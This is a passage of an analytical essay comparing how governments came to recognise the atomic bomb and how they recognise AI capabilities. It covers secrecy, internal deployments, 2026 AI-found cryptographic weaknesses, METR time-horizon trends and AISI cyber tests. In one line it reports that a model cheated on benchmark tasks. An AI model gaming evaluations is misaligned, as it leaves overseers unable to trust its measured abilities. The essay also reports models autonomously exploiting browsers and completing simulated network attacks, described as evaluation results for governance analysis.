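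Secrecy itself revealed some information. By Ord's account, the Soviets realised in 1940 that the Americans must be working on a bomb because the names of prominent physicists and chemists were disappearing from the journals. The first release of the Smyth Report, in August 1945, had a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which by-products of fission absorb neutrons and suppress the reaction. Officials removed it from the second release. Soviet readers compared the two versions sentence by sentence and concluded from the deletion that the problem was important.

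The Soviet government also had spies. In September 1941 John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, sent Moscow a summary of the MAUD report. American scientists learned of the British results at about the same time, perhaps slightly later. Although the Soviet government had better information than most, it was fighting off the German invasion and was slower than most to act.

Scholars disagree about what the secrecy achieved. In Hatz's summary, Katja Grace credits Szilard with limited or ambiguous success at best, though his efforts probably contributed to the later censorship and made physicists more aware of where their research could lead. Zaidi and Dafoe are more critical, arguing that secrecy can badly damage both an organisation's ability to deliberate and the trust that cooperation requires.

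### Secrecy at home

The secrecy worked better against Americans. Vannevar Bush told Roosevelt that it would be "ruinous" to defend a request for funds before an appropriations committee, as Wellerstein recounts in his essay for the Federation of American Scientists. The early money therefore came from funds that the president could spend at his discretion. When members of Congress tried to audit the project, officials scolded them and sent them away. Eventually the administration told a small group of politicians about the project, and their job was to approve the money and keep their colleagues quiet. Most of the project's own workers did not know what they were making.

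Voters usually push a government towards recognising something in stages. People come across it and form opinions, pollsters and journalists report those opinions, candidates find that they affect votes, and legislators hold hearings or write laws. Between 1940 and 1945 this process could not start, because voters could not ask a congressman about a bomb they had never heard of. The American government had to reach belief and commitment entirely from within, through a handful of scientists and officials, which is one reason so much depended on how well those few people did their jobs.

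### What anyone can see of AI

AI companies need customers, so they cannot hide their main work as the Manhattan Project did. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in October 2025. In a Pew Research Center survey published a month earlier, half of American adults said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37 percent in 2021. Both figures are more than a year old. The public already knew far more about AI then than it had known about fission before Hiroshima.

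Developers also announce what their models can do, even when this might alarm people. In September 2026 OpenAI said that Astra, a model it was about to release, had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would get its most powerful cyber capabilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Competitors and foreign governments could therefore learn how capable the model was. OpenAI had a commercial reason to disclose this, because it and Anthropic were both preparing to go public and had to convince investors that their businesses were growing and governments that their models were safe.

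Anyone can also follow the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in their quarterly results, whereas Soviet physicists had to infer the American effort from names missing from physics journals. If OpenAI and Anthropic list their shares, they too will have to publish accounts and describe the risks to their business.

Open papers and public products let voters press their governments about AI, as nobody could about the bomb. California and New York have passed laws on frontier AI, which no legislature could have done for fission in 1943. But voters raise concerns about what they encounter, such as a chatbot their children use or a data centre near their homes. They have no direct experience of models that developers have not released, and neither do most of the people they elect.

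### What stays inside the companies

Developers use their newest models internally before they sell them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) describes weeks or months of internal testing and refinement before a possible release. It also counts released models as internal use when staff run them with enhanced capabilities, wider access or weaker safety filters. Outsiders who see only the public version can therefore underestimate the model.

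*The Hidden AI Frontier* (Acharya and Delaney, 2025) gives an example of a withheld model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it had another model that had performed at gold-medal level in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition, which it was not going to release for months. The public knew about this model because OpenAI had announced the result. Outsiders cannot count the models that a company has not announced.

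The delay before release could grow. The version of the article on AI Frontiers argues that a company whose AI speeds up its own research has every reason to keep that system to itself. Some important systems might then never be released, and the most capable could become invisible to policymakers as well as the public. But a company that has borrowed or raised billions for data centres needs revenue, and it gives up income by holding back its best product. A competitor may also release something similar in the meantime. Withholding a model permanently makes sense only if using it is worth more than selling it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers increasingly use internal models to automate AI research, which makes this more plausible.

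Some laws cover companies' internal use of AI models, but only to a limited extent. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act both address the risks of internal use, as does the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The two state laws require a company to describe how it reduces risk and to follow its own plan, but they set no minimum standard for the plan. Companies must also send the authorities periodic reports that the public does not see. Charnock and colleagues found little guidance on what developers should disclose about internal models, and they propose disclosing capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance.

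It is unclear whether the EU's main AI law applies to a model that a company uses only internally. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) gives arguments on both sides. If the law does not apply, a European regulator could have extensive powers over a chatbot but none under that law over the stronger model that helped to build it.

### The cryptography findings of 2026

Within a few months in 2026, AI research went from open to closed in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps passwords, payments and messages private.

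Although Anthropic had withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release, in July it still published two attacks that its researchers had discovered using the model (*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other works against a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected any system in use, so publishing them carried little risk.

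The later findings were more serious. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and had always been there. The companies reported them to the American government, restricted access to them, and decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics.

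The government had known for some time about AI's progress towards breaking encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that officials and the leading developers had been discussing it privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's code-breaking agency, that they were making much faster progress than expected on the relevant mathematics. They had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause. VandeHei was unsure whether all of them did, but a Reuters story carried by The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, cited two unnamed sources who said all three had. One of the sources said Anthropic had been holding off since October, and Google's work had nearly stopped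 in November.

The public learned about this in pieces over one week. On Monday 30 November Anthropic announced that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the post-quantum standards. Independent cryptographers said the attack was not practical. On Wednesday the NSA urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption, because AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Paoletto notes in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that the NSA did not say which systems. The same day the NSA and two other government offices said there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

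Outsiders tried to work out what the warning referred to. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, could not tell whether it was Anthropic's lattice research, but they noticed that the NSA had written of "companies" in the plural and had left the lattice-based standards unchanged. Both clues suggested that the warning was about something else, and on Saturday the companies confirmed that it was unrelated to the research. The NSA had also told operators to remove several encryption methods, including some that protect websites and cryptocurrencies, without saying that anyone had weakened them. The price of bitcoin plunged. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, write that by Saturday an American official was telling reporters that "people don't need to hoard food".

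The partial silence gave foreign governments a clue, as the missing names in the physics journals had. Ord considers the feasibility of a bomb one of the most important atomic secrets, and the December announcements revealed a similar secret. Any government with capable AI models now knows that such models can find weaknesses in cryptography people rely on, and that the flaws are mathematical, though it still has to find them. But the companies could hardly have urged everyone to change their encryption without giving a reason, and they argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

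The fission model's second claim fits AI well in this one field, cryptography, where researchers first published, then withheld, and officials may now take over deciding what to withhold. The NSA is considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry and to demand a first look at significant findings, according to sources cited by The Jerusalem Post. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. News of the proposals came just over four months after Anthropic's July publication, whereas American physicists went on publishing for about a year after the Paris papers of spring 1939.

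The claim fits less well when it comes to who can no longer follow the work. When Szilard persuaded Fermi and Turner to withhold their findings, the American government had barely begun to take an interest. In 2026 the NSA learned of the weaknesses months before the public did. VandeHei also reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than people realise, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He names no sources for this, and the government has not published its testing framework. If he is right, a few American officials know quite well what the most advanced models can do, while state regulators, most of Congress and many foreign governments have to wait for an announcement.

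### Judging the frontier by the product

An official in 2026 can learn about AI without a letter like the one Einstein sent Roosevelt about fission. She has probably used it, as have many of the people who vote for her government, and she may well believe that it is real and important. But her idea of AI comes from the product she knows, so it is natural for her to assume that the best models are only slightly better.

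A public product is a poor guide to what its developer's models can do in the areas that matter most to a security ministry. It may be months behind the models its developer uses internally, and the developer has limited what it will do. OpenAI kept Astra's strongest cyber capabilities for trusted testers. Anthropic and OpenAI are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. An official who asks a public chatbot to find such an attack should get a refusal or a poor answer, and she could not tell from either whether the company's best internal model could find one.

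Perrin's estimate of 13 tons would have similarly misled an official in 1940, but few officials read physics journals, and those who knew nothing about uranium at least knew they had to ask someone. A person who uses AI every day may feel less need to ask. Even the NSA, which has some of the most capable code-breakers in the world, learned of the weaknesses because the companies reported them.

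## A sudden jump against steady growth

The fission model's third claim is that a decisive capability arrives in one jump, with no weaker version to watch beforehand. The atomic bomb was a jump by some measures but not by others. AI has mostly improved steadily and very fast, so officials fall behind when their information is out of date. If a government's picture of AI is six months old, its accuracy depends on how much the models improved in those six months.

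### The size of the bomb's jump

Fat Man, the plutonium bomb that destroyed much of Nagasaki, weighed about 4.7 tonnes and exploded with the force of about 21,000 tonnes of TNT, roughly 4,500 times the energy of the same weight of TNT. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) reports that in 1940 nobody had made an explosive even twice as effective as TNT.

AI Impacts, a research group that looks for historical precedents for AI, measures a discontinuity by how many years the old trend would have taken to reach the new level. Gunpowder, the earliest explosive, was about half as strong as TNT, and the best explosive of 1942 was a little under twice as strong as TNT. Strength therefore doubled nearly twice in more than eleven centuries, or about once every 600 years. Reaching 4,500 times the strength of TNT would have taken another eleven doublings. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear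 weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the jump at about 7,000 years of progress. Assuming a straight-line trend or leaving out gunpowder still gives more than 3,000 years.

The jump disappears when measured in energy per dollar. At 2014 prices, a ton of TNT cost about $10,500 in 1920, and enough ammonium nitrate for the same blast cost about $5,600. Each early plutonium bomb cost roughly $335 million to produce and yielded about 20 kilotons, or $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent. Dividing the whole cost of the Manhattan Project among the nine bombs built by 1946 raises that figure to about $111,000. The comparison is rough because AI Impacts took the price of one bomb from an anecdote, and the conventional prices cover only the explosive, without casings or fuses. But the group found no clear sign that the first atomic bombs delivered more explosive energy per dollar than conventional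 explosives.

One could object that energy per dollar was chosen to make the jump disappear. The right measure depends on the decision. A treasury that wanted the most explosive for its money had no reason to buy atomic bombs in 1945. An air force cared about how much damage one aircraft could do, so weight mattered far more than price. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, similarly argues in *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* that war is sensitive to energy density, whereas nuclear power, which competes with coal on cost, does not seem to have been a major discontinuity.

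Christiano thinks the case for a jump is much stronger for nuclear weapons than for any other technology. There are only a few kinds of stored energy, with a huge gap between chemical and nuclear, so no explosive of intermediate strength could have come first. The critical mass also ruled out a small, cheap atomic bomb. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* compares this to a shop that sells toothpaste only in large buckets. People would probably still buy a bucket, but they would often spend less if the shop also sold small tubes. Similarly, a government that wanted an atomic bomb had reason to spend a great deal at once.

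An official in 1940 who studied the performance of explosives would have found no sign that the atomic bomb was coming. The evidence was in nuclear physics, which she would have needed someone to explain.

### How researchers track AI

AI researchers do have performance trends to study. The best known comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's measure, the 50 percent time horizon. This is the length of tasks, judged by how long they take people, that a model completes half the time.

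To find it, METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful attempts take. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. In its simplest form, the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *h* is the time horizon and *b* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

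The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long a model can run unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also warns that the tasks are cleaner than real work, because they are self-contained and a computer can check the answers. The human testers knew no more about each project than a new hire would.

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The highest score rose about 14 points a year after September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this feature had improved 6 points a year, according to Epoch AI. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above the previous best. Growth of 14 points a year from the 147 that OpenAI's o3 scored in April 2025 would have reached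 about 169 by then, so Fable 5.2 was roughly four months ahead of the trend. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, call the jump notable but "just one data point".

Progress looks much more abrupt on individual benchmarks. When Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest level of Epoch's mathematics test, launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5 percent. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

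Steady improvement can produce this pattern. At 5 percent, a model's odds of solving a problem are 1 to 19, and at 97.6 percent they are about 41 to 1, so the odds grew nearly 800-fold in fourteen months. If they had grown at a constant rate, the score would have stayed near zero for a long time, risen from 10 to 90 percent in about nine months, and then flattened near the top. Someone who checked the benchmark once a year could have seen a score near zero one year and near 100 percent the next.

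### How fast, and how sure

In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since the record began in 2019, and about every 131 days for models released since 2023. The low end of the range for the second figure was 107 days. The summer before, Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had estimated a doubling time of about 135 days for 2025, down from 185 for 2024.

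METR's latest update, published on 20 November 2026, uses longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the doubling time in METR's earlier plot at four months and reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

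The horizon of any one recent model is very uncertain. METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. Understanding AI reports that David Rein of METR insisted the estimate was extremely noisy. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite at the time took people 16 hours or longer, so it had few tasks that such a model was likely to fail. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol caused a different problem by cheating on some tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the runs with cheating as failures, 71 if it left them out, and more than 270 if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of the three robust.

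The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons it comes from. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never moved by more than 10 percent. This makes sense, because an error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same amount doesn't change the doubling time. However, METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that might change the doubling time and that the check could not test.

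The doublings may also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. Some of the earlier growth may have been easy for this reason. Frontier models are now well beyond that range, and above it difficulty rises roughly with the logarithm of the time people take.

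Naam (2026) makes a more serious criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compares horizons projected from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their internal AI use. At 80 percent reliability, the projections are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than projected. If the internal figures are the better guide, an official who has read METR's graph may overestimate what AI can do in an ordinary office.

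Progress also differs by kind of task. In METR's November tests, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a speed-up on three of four measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. On the fourth, which gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, a single straight line fitted best. Someone whose impression of AI is a year old may therefore be badly out of date about its coding but still fairly accurate about its judgement.

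### What a late picture costs

The cost of being late follows from the doubling time. If a capability doubles every *d* months, its level at time *t* is proportional to 2^(*t*/*d*). An official whose picture is *L* months old has in mind the level at *t* − *L*. Dividing the true level by the one she has in mind gives

2^(*L*/*d*)

As long as *d* stays the same, a picture that is six months old is wrong by the same factor in any year. With a doubling time of four months, the factor is 2.8 for a six-month-old picture and 8 for a year-old one. The last column of the table uses 24 months, the time Washington took to go from paying attention to the bomb to believing in it.

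| Doubling time | 6 months old | 12 months old | 24 months old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 107 days (low end of METR's range since 2023) | 3.3 | 10.6 | 113 |
| 4 months (round figure) | 2.8 | 8 | 64 |
| 131 days (METR's estimate since 2023) | 2.6 | 6.9 | 48 |
| 196 days (METR's estimate since 2019) | 1.9 | 3.6 | 13 |

At six months the rows are fairly close, so someone deciding how often to brief a minister does not need a very precise doubling time. At 24 months they range from 13 to 113, so the official is very wrong, but the size of her error is hard to estimate.

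The measured horizons fit the formula only roughly. An official who formed her view of AI from GPT-5 in August 2025 would have thought of it as handling tasks a little over two hours long. Six months later, METR's central estimate for Opus 4.6 was about five times that, whereas doubling every four months predicts a factor of 2.8. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is so uncertain that the true factor could have been anywhere from about 2 to 29.

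The factor applies to this measure, and the same delay would look different on another. On Epoch's index, a year's delay since late 2024 comes to about 14 points. On FrontierMath Tier 4, it could have been most of the range between a failing score and a nearly perfect one. None of these numbers measures how much the missing year matters for policy, which depends on what the newer models can do that the older ones could not.

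A slow government copes better with a sudden jump than with steady growth, because it has to learn about the jump only once. In October 1941 Vannevar Bush told Roosevelt that a uranium bomb was feasible, and that fact never went out of date. Had Roosevelt heard it a year later, he would have lost a year, but he would then have understood the matter just as well. A briefing on what AI can do starts to go out of date at once, and an official who gets no update is wrong by a factor of 8 a year later, however good the briefing was.

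The contrast is weaker after 1945, because nuclear weapons kept improving. By Grace's figures, the best nuclear weapon went from 4,500 times as potent as TNT in 1945 to 5 million times in 1960, doubling about every eighteen months. A general who still had Fat Man in mind in 1960 would have underestimated the best weapon by a factor of about 1,100, though he would have been right that nuclear weapons could decide a war. Officials likewise need to learn only once that AI is important, but they need to keep updating their knowledge of what it can do, and those who know it is important may not notice that the rest of their knowledge is out of date.

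People who follow AI for a living fall behind too. In January 2026, when the longest time horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, forecast that it would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March the estimate for Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that her forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative, though she had known the trend and allowed for the possibility that it was speeding up.

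The formula understates the error if *d* is shrinking. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). If the doubling time of the horizon fell from four months to two, a year-old picture would be wrong by a factor of 64 instead of 8. METR's estimate is for a capability index at one company, so it does not translate directly into a doubling time for horizons. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

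Even so, the estimate surprised professional forecasters. The AI Futures Project, a group that models how soon AI could automate AI research, had updated its forecasts less than three months earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take METR's report to imply that AI has sped up progress 1.7-fold. Even the most aggressive of their earlier forecasts had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, proposed testing whether AI is still developing normally by checking whether simple scaling models continue to predict performance. By that test the results of 2026 are mixed, since forecasters predicted the direction correctly but underestimated the speed.

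### Will the important changes be gradual?

Christiano made the best-known case for gradual change in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He argued that before anyone can build an AI that does some valuable job superbly, someone can probably build one that does it a little worse. The slightly worse system would still be worth a lot of money, so with many developers competing, somebody will build and sell it first. By the time extremely powerful AI exists, somewhat weaker AI will already have changed the economy. Christiano's testable prediction is that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles over a single year.

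Although people call this view "slow takeoff", it implies that AI becomes important sooner, because the weaker systems matter too. It also implies that governments get warnings from products, profits and accidents before the most dangerous systems arrive. The bomb was an exception because nothing between chemical and nuclear explosives was physically possible, and Christiano saw no comparable gap in AI.

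People who expect sudden change often cite human evolution. Human brains are only a few times larger than chimpanzee brains, but only humans have built a technological civilisation. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting for the ability to build technology, so there was no pressure for the intermediate stages to be good at it. AI developers, by contrast, are trying to make every model useful.

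Another reply accepts that capability grows smoothly but argues that its effects can still jump. Uranium's behaviour changes sharply at one point as more is slowly added. If *k*, the average number of new fissions each fission causes, is 0.99, the reaction dies out, but if it is 1.01, the reaction grows. Grace thinks writers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, have this threshold in mind when they compare AI with the bomb. The threshold is unrelated to the 4,500-fold jump in explosive power, which came from the gap between chemical and nuclear energy.

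There were several such thresholds in 2026. Software developers often publish a security fix before it reaches every user, and an attacker can study the fix to find the hole it closes. This once took considerable skill and time, or access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. In Epoch's experiments, GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, used such fixes to break into six recent versions of Firefox without human help, for about $1,000 each. Bogaart and colleagues add that Epoch could not do the same with Chrome, though a stronger model might. The model had therefore crossed the threshold for Firefox but not for Chrome. A security ministry that watched only the model's general scores would have seen only an ordinary improvement.

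Cryptography works the same way. A cipher is as safe as before if a model almost finds a flaw in it, but a slightly better model may find the flaw, and then everyone using the cipher would have to replace it.

AI research itself may have a threshold. Tom Davidson uses an economist-style model of a loop in which better AI supplies more research labour, which adds to total research effort, which produces better AI. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) observes that a moderate rise in Epoch's index recently led to a large rise in useful research labour. Whether the loop can keep accelerating without more computing power is a separate question, much like whether *k* is above 1 in a chain reaction. Davidson became only moderately more confident that it can. Research has sped up about twofold without running short of computing power for experiments, but a shortage could still come later.

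Christiano's argument is consistent with thresholds, because weaker versions of these capabilities did come first. Anthropic's July attacks on cryptography, which affected no system in use, were public months before the companies announced more serious findings in December. GLM 5.3, which broke into Firefox but not Chrome, is likewise a weaker version of a model that could break into both. A trend line predicts when a model will reach a given score, but nobody knows in advance which score is enough to break a particular browser. Officials therefore get warned that a capability is coming, but not when it will arrive.

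Whether AI models have made a sudden jump depends partly on which models an observer can see. Claude Mythos Preview looked like a jump when Anthropic announced it, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* put the gain at more than eight months of progress in two months. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could be consistent with a single step at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. That explanation no longer fits when Anthropic's unreleased models are added to the graph, and progress appears to have sped up more generally. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, looked at the same data and preferred a combination of a substantial jump at Mythos and a moderate acceleration afterwards.

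Even on the interpretation that most supports a jump in AI, the jump was small compared with the bomb's. Being six months ahead of schedule amounts to about one and a half doublings at a rate of one every four months, whereas Fat Man was more than eleven doublings above the best earlier explosive. But a government that learns about models only when they are released can see a series of sudden jumps where the developer sees fairly steady progress, and it may wrongly conclude that nobody could have predicted them.

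### Late since when?

The recognition lag for fission is naturally measured from the discovery in December 1938, but AI has no comparable starting date. The lag could be measured from any of several events. The American chip controls of October 2022 came ten years after the machine-learning boom of 2012, nearly three years after the scaling laws of 2020, almost two months before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and almost two years before the first reasoning models in September 2024.

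A government's lag in recognising AI is well defined only for a named capability. It runs from the day a model could first do a particular thing, such as break into an up-to-date browser for $1,000, to the day officials believed it could. A government can be early on one capability and late on another. A single figure for how late it is makes sense only if it catches up before the next important capability arrives. With a four-month doubling time and a twelve-month delay, it is always three doublings behind.

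For a technology that grows steadily, the age of officials' information is a more useful measure than the time since discovery. One can estimate that age by finding when a model first had the strongest capability that a briefing or law describes. The estimate should include the time developers used the model before release. If a company used a model for two months before selling it, and an official's information comes from products released six months ago, she is eight months behind, which is a factor of 4 at one doubling every four months.

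Outsiders often cannot calculate how long an AI capability existed before the government learned of it. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI withheld the exact dates on which their models had found the cryptographic weaknesses, so the public cannot know how long it took for the NSA to hear of those capabilities.

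## What convinces officials, from calculation to working product

Officials who hear of a capability promptly may still not believe in it. The case for an atomic bomb in 1941 rested on calculations, whereas officials in 2026 could watch an AI model break into a test network. Seeing a working model quickly persuaded them that AI threatened the security of banks. But it was much less useful for predicting what later models would do, and the physicists' calculations were a better basis for prediction.

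### Deciding before the first chain reaction

In the summer of 1940, months after the Uranium Committee began meeting, physicists still could not decide whether a chain reaction was possible, according to Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Statement Of The Problem*, a chapter of the Smyth Report. The American government committed itself to the bomb in September 1942, three months before Enrico Fermi's team at the University of Chicago produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction and almost three years before the first test explosion in July 1945.

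Nobody could offer officials a small demonstration of an atomic bomb. A chemist can set off a gram of a new explosive, but uranium-235 will not explode below its critical mass. The MAUD Committee (1941) told the British government that "the main principle cannot be tested on a small scale", and that even the smallest possible bomb would take much time and money.

In May 1941, an American review group led by Compton put the chance of a chain reaction in ordinary uranium at better than even, and thought it might come within 18 months if the work had enough support. The forecast was very accurate, as Fermi's reactor worked about eighteen and a half months later. But it concerned a reactor running on slow neutrons, so it did little to convince officials in Washington that a bomb could be ready during the war.

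### From tons to kilograms

What convinced officials was an estimate of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed. The figure changed enormously in two years.

| Date | Who made the estimate | Critical mass |
|---|---|---|
| May 1939 | Francis Perrin | 44 tons of uranium, or 13 with a neutron reflector |
| March 1940 | Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls | 600 grams of uranium-235 |
| July 1941 | MAUD Committee | about 10 kilograms of uranium-235 |
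| November 1941 | American scientific review | 2 to 100 kilograms of uranium-235 |

The second figure came from a calculation that takes only a few lines. Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, began with the average distance a neutron travels through the metal before it hits a nucleus. This distance, the mean free path, is

λ = 1 / (*n*σ)

where *n* is the number of nuclei in a cubic centimetre and σ is the cross-section, the target area that each nucleus presents to a neutron. They assumed a density of 15 grams per cubic centimetre and a cross-section of 10⁻²³ square centimetres, which makes the mean free path 2.6 centimetres. If each fission releases 2.3 neutrons, the gains balance the losses through the surface when the radius is 0.8 times the mean free path, or 2.1 centimetres. A sphere of that size weighs about 600 grams, and they suggested one kilogram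 as a suitable size for a bomb.

Frisch and Peierls also quantified the need for fast neutrons. The reaction takes at least a ten-thousandth of a second to grow by a factor of 2.7 with slow neutrons, but only four billionths of a second with fast ones. They wrote a second paper for readers who were not physicists, in which they said that the blast would probably destroy the centre of a big city.

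The calculation's weak point was the cross-section of uranium-235 for fast neutrons, which nobody had measured, so Frisch and Peierls relied on theory. Halving the cross-section doubles the radius of the critical sphere and makes it eight times as heavy, so the critical mass is very sensitive to this number. *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024), a reanalysis of the physics, found their critical mass far too low but their reasoning fundamentally sound.

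The conclusion held despite the error because the margin was so large. The Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, about a hundred times the 1940 estimate of the critical mass, and an aircraft could still carry it. The MAUD Committee similarly admitted that the critical size was uncertain, but thought its best estimate was very unlikely to be wrong by enough to change the general conclusions.

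Critical mass also determined whether a factory could make a bomb in time. Ord points out that the cost of a bomb depends on the amount of uranium-235 it needs multiplied by the work of separating each kilogram. The MAUD Committee proposed a plant that would produce about one kilogram a day, enough for three bombs a month if each needed ten kilograms. If a bomb had needed ten tons, the same plant would have taken 27 years to make one. Niels Bohr had said in 1939 that a bomb was impossible "unless you turn the United States into one huge factory". The committee wrote that it too had started with "more skepticism than belief".

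The committee badly underestimated the cost. It priced the plant at £5 million, or $20 million at the wartime exchange rate, but the American uranium-235 plants cost at least $870 million, more than 40 times as much. Their output was close to what the British plan called for. By the end of the war they made enough uranium-235 for one Hiroshima-type bomb every two months, which works out at about 26 kilograms a month, against the planned 30. The committee also expected material for a first bomb by the end of 1943, about a year and a half too early, and wrongly dismissed plutonium.

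The roughly correct figure for critical mass outweighed several wrong numbers because officials could judge from it whether a bomb was possible, the question that had held them back. The cost mattered more to their decision to build a bomb than to their belief that one could work. A minister who had seen the true cost in 1941 might have believed in the bomb and still declined to build it.

Another advantage of the figure was that a second group of scientists could check it. Gosling writes that the MAUD report gave the Americans specific plans from scientists whom Vannevar Bush, his colleague James Conant and the president all respected. Bush then asked a new committee of the National Academy of Sciences to work out the critical mass and destructive power, partly to verify the British results.

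### What a working product proves

AI has no equivalent of the critical mass. Nobody can calculate from the scaling laws how much computing power would let a model take over a bank's network. But officials can watch a model try, whereas nobody could watch an atomic bomb test before July 1945.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April 2026. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports several results, none of which settles on its own how dangerous the model is. Mythos Preview succeeded at 73 percent of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a simulated attack on a company network, whose 32 steps would take a person about 20 hours. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed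 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

A demonstration of this kind proves that a model can do at least what it did, but a failed attempt proves much less. Someone who watched a single attempt at the network attack would have had a 70 percent chance of seeing the model fail. The test network had no staff defending it, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model could break into a well-defended system.

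A demonstration also doesn't show what the next version will do. Mythos Preview failed AISI's second simulated attack, on industrial equipment. About a month later, a newer version of the model completed that attack in three of ten attempts and the company-network attack in six of ten, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. Frisch and Peierls, by contrast, described a weapon five years before anyone built it.

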